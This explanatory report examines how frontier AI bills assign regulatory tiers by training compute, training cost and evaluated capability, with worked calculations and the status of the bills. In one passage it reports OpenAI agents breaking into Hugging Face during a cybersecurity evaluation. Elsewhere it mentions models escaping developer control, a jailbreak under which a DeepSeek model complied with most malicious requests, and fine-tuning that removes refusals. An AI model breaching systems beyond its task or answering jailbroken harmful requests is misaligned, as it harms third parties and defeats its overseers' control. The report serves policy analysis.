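# How frontier AI bills assign regulatory tiers: compute, training cost, evaluated capability and combinations

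## What a tier trigger does and what each kind can measure

Frontier AI bills are laws, proposed or in force, that place safety duties on the companies building the most advanced general-purpose AI models. "Frontier" means the state of the art at a given time, so the label shifts as newer models appear. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven in May 2026, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The American bills aim at rare and very large harms, such as help with building a biological weapon, a major cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the current rules all set a very high threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

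Hardly any AI software could contribute to harm on that scale. A law that put the same duties on every developer would burden thousands of harmless products or have duties too light to do much about the few dangerous ones. Legislators therefore sort models or developers into tiers, which are classes that carry the same legal duties. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act, defended the bill by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and argued that it would leave startups free to build. The line between tiers can fall in the wrong place, so that a dangerous model escapes the duties or the developer of a harmless one has to take precautions that protect nobody.

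### Trigger, duty and update rule

People debating these bills often conflate three parts of a tier rule. The trigger is the measurable condition that puts a model or developer in a tier. The duty is what the law requires for models or developers in that tier. The update rule sets who may later change the threshold, and in which direction.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three tiers. The lowest covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The two higher tiers depend on the company's revenue and its spending on AI development. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases it, and must tell the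 government about serious safety incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly independent audit. A "very large" developer must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department that continually reviews the company's safeguards.

A tier's trigger and the duty it imposes can vary independently. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require any developer above a compute threshold to submit its systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before selling them. The bill could be called either compute-based or evaluation-based, since compute determines which developers are covered and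 evaluation is what they must do. An argument against compute as a trigger is therefore not an argument against testing as a duty, and evidence that tests are unreliable does not show that the law covers the wrong companies.

Update rules get less attention, although the effect of a fixed threshold changes over time. Sexton cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by June 2025 and only a handful had passed 10^26. The projection for 2030 is 239 models above 10^26. A threshold that once covered a few companies would then cover many, which is a reason to raise it. But developers also keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computation, so a model below the threshold may come to match one that legislators meant to cover, which is a reason to lower it.

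The FRONTIER Act's July text deals with only one of these drifts. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but the text gives no power to lower them. The standard the Under Secretary must apply could justify lower thresholds as well as higher ones. It says the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, with advances in algorithmic efficiency among the factors to weigh. An Under Secretary who concluded that smaller models had become dangerous would have to ask Congress for a new law.

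The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 used by California and New York. According to Sexton, the EU authorities may adjust this threshold and may also designate a model below it because of its capabilities. California and New York have no such power of designation.

### What each quantity measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which computers repeatedly adjust as they feed data through the model to improve its outputs. This usually takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Sexton compares compute to the number of times the beads of an abacus move during a calculation. The usual unit is FLOP, for floating-point operations. The similar abbreviation FLOPS stands for floating-point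 operations *per second*, which measures a machine's speed. The legal thresholds count total operations, though CSIS mistakenly describes them as operations per second.

Training often continues after the main run. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data to add a skill or change its behaviour. A model may cross a threshold only if the law adds this later work to the total, as the FRONTIER Act does.

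The 10^26 threshold in American policy comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more compute than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state bills had already adopted the number, as CSIS notes, and the FRONTIER Act now uses it too.

Training cost is the price of that computation, which most bills calculate at the market rate for renting the same machines from a cloud provider. It is the measure closest to what people mean when they say that a rule should spare small companies. Training cost applies to a single model, whereas the money triggers in the FRONTIER Act measure the revenue and total AI spending of a company and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months, so they sort developers by size. Compute, training cost and company size are all input triggers,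 meaning that they measure what went into a model or who made it, not what it can do.

A capability evaluation is a test or expert study of whether a model can do something dangerous. Evaluators may ask the model exam questions on virology, have it try to break into a simulated company network, or compare how far novices get on a hazardous task with and without its help. The result depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out the model's full ability through better prompts, tools or further training. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stricter duties begin. Of the quantities a law might use, evaluated capability is the most closely related to the harm legislators worry about, but it is also the hardest to turn into a single number that a company and a regulator would both arrive at.

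### When each quantity becomes known

Compute can be worked out before training starts, from the plan. Suppose a developer reserves 100,000 chips, each of which sustains 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 5 × 10^19 operations per second, and they reach 10^26 after two million seconds, or about 23 days. The same plan gives the cost. Those 23 days come to roughly 56 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour is about $111 million and at $3 an hour about $167 million. The company needs figures like these anyway to book the machines and raise the money. (The example also shows a difference between the two measures: when the rental price changes, the cost moves and the model stays the same.)

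Plans change, and a model's total compute can keep growing after the main training run. A developer might stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, below an American threshold of 10^26, and then use another 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning. Under a rule that counts both, the model crosses the threshold months after the company decided it was outside the law. An input trigger therefore gives early and mostly reliable notice, but a developer near the threshold has to keep counting compute after the main run.

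Capability can be measured only once there is a model to test. Developers can save and examine partly trained copies and extrapolate from earlier and smaller models, but Sexton describes the new abilities of frontier models as unpredictable, and events in 2026 support this. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which reportedly could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. CSIS describes how the White House, until then firmly against new rules, began to consider a government review of such models before release. In June it settled on a voluntary scheme. The administration was responding to an ability that was discovered in an existing model and that no planning document for the training run could have established.

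Harm is the last thing a trigger could measure, because most misuse can cause harm only after release, when outsiders can use the model. Even then, the model's abilities may keep changing as users connect it to new tools. The FRONTIER Act accounts for such changes by providing that a developer may have to reassess a released model's catastrophic risk after opening it to fine-tuning, publishing its weights or adding a significant feature. A law that applied only after harm occurred would be an ordinary liability rule and would not need tiers.

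This order matters because several of the duties are most useful if they begin early. A company has to protect a model's weights from theft as soon as they exist, and building that protection takes time. To have qualified staff ready, a regulator needs to know that a large training run is coming. Developers also use their models internally before any customer sees them, and the framework that the U.S. House bill requires must cover that internal use as well as the decision to release.

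A model can cause harm while it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded by seeking new language on keeping models contained. A containment duty that began only after a test had shown a model to be dangerous would have started too late to cover this incident.

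For duties that must start before or during training, legislators can use only input measures and the developer's history. Evaluations can sort models into tiers later, but only if someone is already required to run them, and that requirement needs its own trigger. Sexton wants definitions to become capability-based but accepts compute as a workable proxy. These positions are compatible if compute determines the initial tier and officials may add models later based on evidence of what they can do, which is roughly the European arrangement. The information available early is a poor guide to capability. A regulator who learns that a company plans a run of 10^26 operations knows that it is attempting something large, but knows very little about whether the resulting model could help anyone build a weapon.

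### The bills and where they stand in December 2026

California's SB 1047 in effect had one tier, because a model was either a "covered model" with the full set of duties or outside the bill. SB 53, which followed it, has two tiers, the FRONTIER Act has three, and the Responsible Advanced AI Act has four. With a single tier, legislators must choose the same threshold for every duty, and SB 1047 included some heavy ones, such as the ability to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such "kill switch" in the newer state bills. With several tiers, legislators can set a low threshold for duties that cost little to meet, such as reporting, and a high one for expensive duties, such as outside verification, but they have more thresholds to define and defend.

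The measures stand as follows, with the dates for the state laws from CSIS:

- EU AI Act: enacted in June 2024 and in force.
- Responsible Advanced AI Act: a model bill of 2024 from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. It is draft text for legislators to take up, and binds nobody.
- SB 1047, California: vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024.
- Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, federal: a Senate bill of 2025, not enacted.
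- SB 53, California: signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026.
- RAISE Act, New York: signed in December 2025.
- SB 315, Illinois: approved in 2026.
- FRONTIER Act, federal: introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, not enacted, with a revised version since November.
- MONITOR Act, federal: a Senate bill that Adam Schiff announced at the start of December 2026.
- SAFE AI Act, federal: a House discussion draft of the same week.

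Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. The bill went the same day to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to Kelley, Subramanyam was still pushing in late August for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

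Trahan published a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by 4 December the revised version was out, but Obernolte was still in talks with Trahan and had not formally joined it. They mention no matching Senate bill. Schiff's MONITOR Act is a separate measure that would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

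The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law it was aimed at. If Congress passed the revised version, a developer in California could be in one tier under federal law and another under SB 53, with different thresholds that different authorities could change.

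## Training compute as a trigger

SB 53 and the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act both use a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, and SB 1047 combined the same number with a minimum cost. To apply this threshold, a developer has to decide which operations to count, and the two California bills, SB 53 and SB 1047, have different rules for this.

### Who counts, and when

Developers measure their own training compute under both SB 53 and SB 1047, since neither bill assigns the task to a public agency. The report that SB 53 requires with each new model covers items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not compute, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation. A company therefore decides for itself whether the law covers it, and the state would probably discover a wrong decision only after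 something else had drawn its attention.

SB 53, the enacted law, applies only to foundation models, meaning models that are trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks. The vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to any AI model of sufficient size, as the copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows. It would have covered a very large model built only for biology, which SB 53 does not. This difference has not yet mattered in practice. A mid-2025 Epoch AI search for large models found no publicly disclosed system in audio, biology or game-playing above even 10^25 operations.

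A developer can enter SB 53's scope well before its model reaches the threshold. The law covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training. Intent is easy to establish for a run of that size, because the company has reserved the chips. It is harder to establish when a company plans 9 × 10^25 operations but may continue if the results look good. The law has no rule for conditional plans, so an investigator would have to work from budgets and internal documents. SB 1047 would have imposed some duties before the initial training of a covered model began.

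### Estimating the total

There are two common ways to estimate compute, one from the design of the model and one from the hardware. The design method starts from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that spend most of their computation multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the results. When a transformer processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Training also needs a backward pass through the network, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

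training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold. A model with half the parameters trained on twice as many tokens would take the same number of operations.

The formula as it stands fits a dense transformer, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which each layer holds many alternative blocks and only a few of them process any given token. For these models, the formula needs the number of parameters active per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives V4-Pro 3.2 × 10^26 operations if all its parameters are counted,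 about three times the American threshold, but only 9.7 × 10^24 if just the active ones are, which is less than a tenth of that threshold and slightly below the EU's 10^25.

The table applies the formula to the dense example and to three DeepSeek models. The figures for the newest model come from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and cover only pretraining, the main training run on a large body of text.

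| Model | Active parameters per token | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense example | 1,000 billion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time and the speed the chips achieve. That speed is well below their rated speed because chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15 to 35 percent of the rated speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

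Where a training run falls in this range can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips, each rated at about 10^15 operations per second, for 60 days. At 15 percent of rated speed, the total is 7.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below SB 53's threshold. At 35 percent, it is 1.8 × 10^26, which is well above it. The developer can tell from its logs whether the model is covered, but a cloud provider that sees only how many chips its customer rented, and for how long, cannot. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists outside verification as one of the advantages of compute, since a provider can check usage without seeing the model, but here the check would be inconclusive without data on achieved speed.

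The two methods can disagree even when both are applied carefully, because a training run repeats some operations. DeepSeek's engineers describe recomputing intermediate results to save memory, and rolling V4 back to an earlier state after its training became unstable. The hardware method counts these repeated operations, but the formula does not. If a developer recomputed the whole forward pass, each parameter would perform eight operations per token instead of six, and a run of 8 × 10^25 operations by the formula would have executed nearly 1.1 × 10^26. The definitions in SB 53 and SB 1047 do not specify which figure to use. Heim and Koessler acknowledged in 2024 that no standard method existed, but thought the details unimportant because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a discrepancy of one third equals about two and a half months of growth.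 Their argument is reasonable for the industry as a whole, but the discrepancy still matters to a company whose two figures fall on either side of a threshold.

### What belongs in the total

Pretraining once accounted for nearly all training compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning typically used around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, arguing that later stages would hardly change the total and that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance described only pretraining. They also argued that a new count for each fine-tuned version would be a large burden, because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often at companies that had no part in building it.

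The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift, within about a year, from ever larger pretraining runs to extensive reinforcement learning on top of an existing model. According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its products through later training alone. Under a rule that counted only pretraining compute, the total would not have changed in that period.

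SB 53, enacted in 2025, specifies which computing counts toward its threshold. The total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treats this as a cumulative count, and the clause is hard to read any other way. SB 1047 had no such clause. Its compute condition covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a separate condition covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 more. Both also set a minimum cost.

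Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and the model meets the cost conditions. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model under SB 53. It becomes one three quarters of the way through the reinforcement learning, when the total passes 10^26. If the company planned both stages from the start, it was a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining.

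Under SB 1047, whether the model is covered depends on what "trained" means. The fine-tuning condition does not apply, even though the 4 × 10^25 used for reinforcement learning exceeds the 3 × 10^25 threshold, because the model was not a covered model when the reinforcement learning began. On a narrow reading, the training condition refers only to the initial run, which stopped at 7 × 10^25, so the model is not covered. The bill supports this reading by defining a developer as someone who performs the "initial training" of a covered model and by treating fine-tuning as a separate activity with its own threshold. On a broad reading, all training before release counts, so the model is covered at 1.1 × 10^26. The bill's definition of fine-tuning supports this reading, since it includes only changes to a covered model or a copy of one. Reinforcement learning on an uncovered model is then not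 fine-tuning under the bill, and is arguably just more training.

The broad reading is closer to the bill's purpose, but under it, a company that decided on the reinforcement learning only after pretraining would have owed duties since before the first run began. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court will have to decide which reading is correct.

SB 1047 had a separate threshold for deciding who was responsible for a model that a second company had modified, and SB 53 has no clear equivalent. If the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations, the original developer remained responsible for the modified copy. Above that, the company doing the fine-tuning became a developer in its own right. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* explains that an earlier draft set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's compute and required the original developer to give others enough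 information to calculate it. A fixed number made that disclosure unnecessary, but it also meant that the threshold would be a smaller share of the original model's compute as models grew.

Suppose a company downloads a model that someone else trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. Under SB 53, the result is a frontier model, because the counting clause includes the original training run and the total exceeds 10^26 operations. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company has used a fifth of the threshold. The definition could also be read to include the original run, which would make the company a frontier developer. The Legislature probably did not intend this wider reading. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of pretraining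 compute, yet anyone who made such a small adjustment to a downloadable model of more than 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer, in a law whose findings mention sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. On the narrower reading, however, a substantially changed model can have no frontier developer.

### Ability that comes from elsewhere

Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes how a developer could use it to produce a smaller model nearly as capable as the original with fewer than 10^25 operations. Fenwick adds that this strategy may fail in Europe, where officials can also classify a model by indicators and benchmarks.

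A rough calculation shows that counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as a recital in the EU's AI Act suggests, would not solve the problem. Suppose the teacher has 10^12 parameters, took 10^26 operations to train, and writes 10^12 tokens of text for the student. Writing needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so the text takes 2 × 10^24 operations. The student has 5 × 10^10 active parameters, and training it on 10^13 tokens, including the teacher's text, takes another 3 × 10^24. The student's total is then 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Neither SB 53's counting clause nor the recital attributes the 10^26 operations that trained the teacher to the student.

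Countries partly disagree about how much this happens. A joint House investigation concluded in November 2026 that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Developers also distil their own models, which doesn't involve extracting capabilities from anyone else's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a standard recipe of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "on-policy distillation", in which a student model learns from a teacher model's corrections to the student's own text.

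The same report shows how synthetic data can transfer ability less directly. DeepSeek had models build their own training exercises. For coding, several AI agents together choose a software project, design a task, set up the tests, attempt the task and inspect it for flaws. The engineers attribute essentially all the gains in this stage to the scale, variety and checkability of this material, and none to new training algorithms. All of this uses compute to make data. The text of SB 53 supports two readings: a developer could argue that this compute belongs to none of the listed categories, and a regulator could answer that it is part of the "computing for" reinforcement learning.

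Training compute totals exclude operations performed after training. Many current models improve their answers by working through a problem at length before they reply. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model below a threshold might become as powerful as one above it if its user runs it with enough compute. He added that these gains level off unless researchers put real effort into using the extra compute well, so simply running a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times longer would not produce proportionate results. Adding this compute to the legal total would not work well, because the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model.

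SB 53 counts a reinforcement learning operation the same as a pretraining operation. The total is well defined, but two models with the same total and a different mix of the two may differ a good deal in ability. Ord's later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more compute at the time of use takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The first reasoning models could improve so much because reinforcement learning had started from a very low base.

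### How well compute predicts ability

It is difficult to test compute as a predictor because most developers of leading models no longer publish how much they used. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not confidently place above or below that threshold. Its estimates exceeded 10^26 for only two of the listed models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch marked as speculative).

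When Epoch lacked better information about a language model, it estimated the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In a check on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a range of roughly 1.1 to 5. At least among reasonably efficient models of that period, benchmark scores therefore place a model within the right order of magnitude of compute, but are often too imprecise to distinguish 7 × 10^25 from 1.5 × 10^26. One of the larger errors was for DeepSeek-V2, which scored like a model with almost five times its actual compute.

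Estimates of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of the 10^26-operation threshold. Epoch's table lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the model as adding another factor of ten in pretraining, which would mean about 2 × 10^26 if the comparison is with GPT-4 and Epoch's figure for that model is right.

Among the very largest models, training compute has become an unreliable guide to capability. In the GPT-4 period, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the ground that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. The largest run known to Epoch AI when it compiled its summary of findings was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. But Transformer's later article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that evaluators did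 not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI soon retired GPT-4.5, which also had a very large pretraining run.

DeepSeek's models are the best-documented example of the opposite case, high ability with low compute. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the U.S. Commerce Department, evaluated three of them against four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model led on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. The evaluators also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This result has no connection with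 compute, but it matters for a threshold because a weaker model that answers almost anything may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

CAISI (2026) tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and gave it 800 points on an overall scale built from nine benchmarks in five fields. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times V4-Pro's. The gap was widest in cyber tasks, where GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent and V4-Pro an estimated 32 percent, and narrow in university-level science questions, at 96 against 90 percent. CAISI concluded that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the leading American models. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because its suite included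 tests that are not public, and V4-Pro did worse on these.

V4-Pro matched the best American models of the previous summer with about 10^25 operations of pretraining. It almost certainly fell below SB 53's compute threshold, since DeepSeek would have had to use more than nine times its pretraining compute on later training to reach it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. If later training counts toward it, as the recital suggests, only about 3 percent more compute would have been enough, so the model would have crossed it only narrowly.

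Better algorithms widen this gap over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. In a recent example from DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash used less than half the pretraining compute of V4-Pro, which came out a few months earlier, by the six-operations formula. Before any later training, it scored slightly higher than V4-Pro on two tests of code writing and on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test (74.1 against 73.5). It scored clearly lower on recall of simple facts (42.3 against 55.2) and on long documents. DeepSeek's description of the two as fully on par is generous, but halving the compute for a roughly comparable model within months is a large change for any fixed threshold.

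Growth in spending increases the number of models above a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 in the low scenario and 80 in the high one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 by the end of 2028. These counts leave out much of what SB 53 regulates, because Epoch counts all the models a developer derives from one pretraining run as a single model, while SB 53 requires a report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version.

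### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute lowers a model's loss (its error on the training task), that lower loss tends to bring more ability, and that more ability tends to bring more risk. Each link is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Its advantages are that a developer knows it before training, can easily calculate it as a single number, and cannot reduce it, with a given algorithm, without making the model worse.

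From this they concluded that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are inexpensive or that a regulator can later lift, such as notifying the government and evaluating the model. The evaluation results should then determine any expensive precautions. They compared this with the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and proceed to a full study only if it does. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), likewise treat thresholds as a way to pre-select models for closer attention, and concede that thresholds are imprecise.

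When a compute threshold used as a filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation. But if it misses a dangerous one, the law may require no evaluation at all, and the mistake can go unnoticed until somebody misuses the model. The filter is therefore justified only if dangerous models rarely fall below the threshold.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is poorly understood and keeps changing, and that policymakers overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer based on the essay, suggested thresholds that change over time, additional ways of choosing models for scrutiny, and clearer rules for counting operations. Heim and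 Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed laws with compute thresholds, which they said mostly use compute to start an inquiry and other evidence to decide the outcome.

Parts of both positions have held up poorly in the two years since. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and ability to be gradual, but the shift to reinforcement learning took about a year and made their advice to count only pretraining outdated. SB 53's counting clause in effect corrects that advice, and it partly provides the clearer rules that Cohere wanted. Hooker's prediction that fixed thresholds would fail has come true for models like V4-Pro, but not for the strongest models, which still come from companies with enormous computing budgets. In 2026, neither CAISI nor Epoch found a low-compute model at the frontier.

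How much the misses matter depends on how dangerous last year's best models were. Most legislators would probably accept the risk from GPT-5, the model V4-Pro matched. Mythos, the vulnerability-finding model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, is a harder case. If the eight-month lag also held for finding vulnerabilities, a developer using a tenth of the threshold would reach a similar level around the end of 2026. V4-Pro's weak results on cyber tasks suggest it might take longer, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed models in cyber ability by only six to seven months.

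SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend to the Legislature whether to change it, with the first recommendation due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are close to the advantages that Heim and Koessler claimed for compute. But any new definition must aim to capture models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the largest training runs grow, that requirement points towards a higher compute threshold, which would leave models like V4-Pro further outside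 the law.

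## Training cost as a trigger

Under SB 1047, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations was covered only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Most people understand dollars more easily than operations, and a dollar threshold seemed to answer the complaint that a law about frontier models would burden start-ups. But the cost of a training run depends on the market for chips as well as on the model, and two reasonable estimates for the same run can differ by a factor of two or more.

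### The definition in SB 1047

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August 2024. Under the bill, the developer calculates training cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The cost is therefore the compute's rental value, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", not what the company paid.

The bill would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In each case, a model had to meet both conditions. The bill would not have covered a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million, or one that cost $300 million but used only 8 × 10^25 operations.

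The dollar figures would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to update both compute figures every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. According to AGORA's copy of the bill, the agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models judged likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal law, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. The agency could not change the dollar figures, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

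The $10 million figure also oddly narrows the definition of "covered model derivatives", the bill's name for modified copies that remained the original developer's responsibility. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that under the June 2024 text, any copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative. The final version adds a cost condition, so a fine-tuned copy is a derivative only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that somebody fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its refusals is neither a covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting slip, since the *Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version, and a court might have corrected it.

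### From operations to dollars

The price of a run follows from its operations in two steps. Dividing the operations by the speed each chip achieves gives the chip-hours, and multiplying these by the rental price gives the cost:

cost = operations ÷ (achieved operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $139 million, so the bill covers a model slightly above the compute threshold. If engineers double the achieved speed, the same run takes 35 million chip-hours and costs about $69 million, so the bill no longer covers the model even though its training is the same.

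In autumn 2026, chip rental prices were above $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) covers the H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that the market still uses as a reference. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53. The B200, a later Nvidia chip, rented for $6.75 an hour in early September, according to the trading platform Ornn, cited in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

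Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usual for training, and the B200 at a little over twice that. The table combines these ratings with Epoch AI's estimate that developers get 15 to 35 percent of rated speed in pretraining.

| Chip and hourly price | Achieved operations per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, $2.00 | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $139 million |
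| Illustration at double speed, $2.00 | 8 × 10^14 | 35 million | $69 million |
| H100, completed rentals, $2.74 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 79 million | $217 million |
| H100, advertised, $3.53 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 79 million | $280 million |
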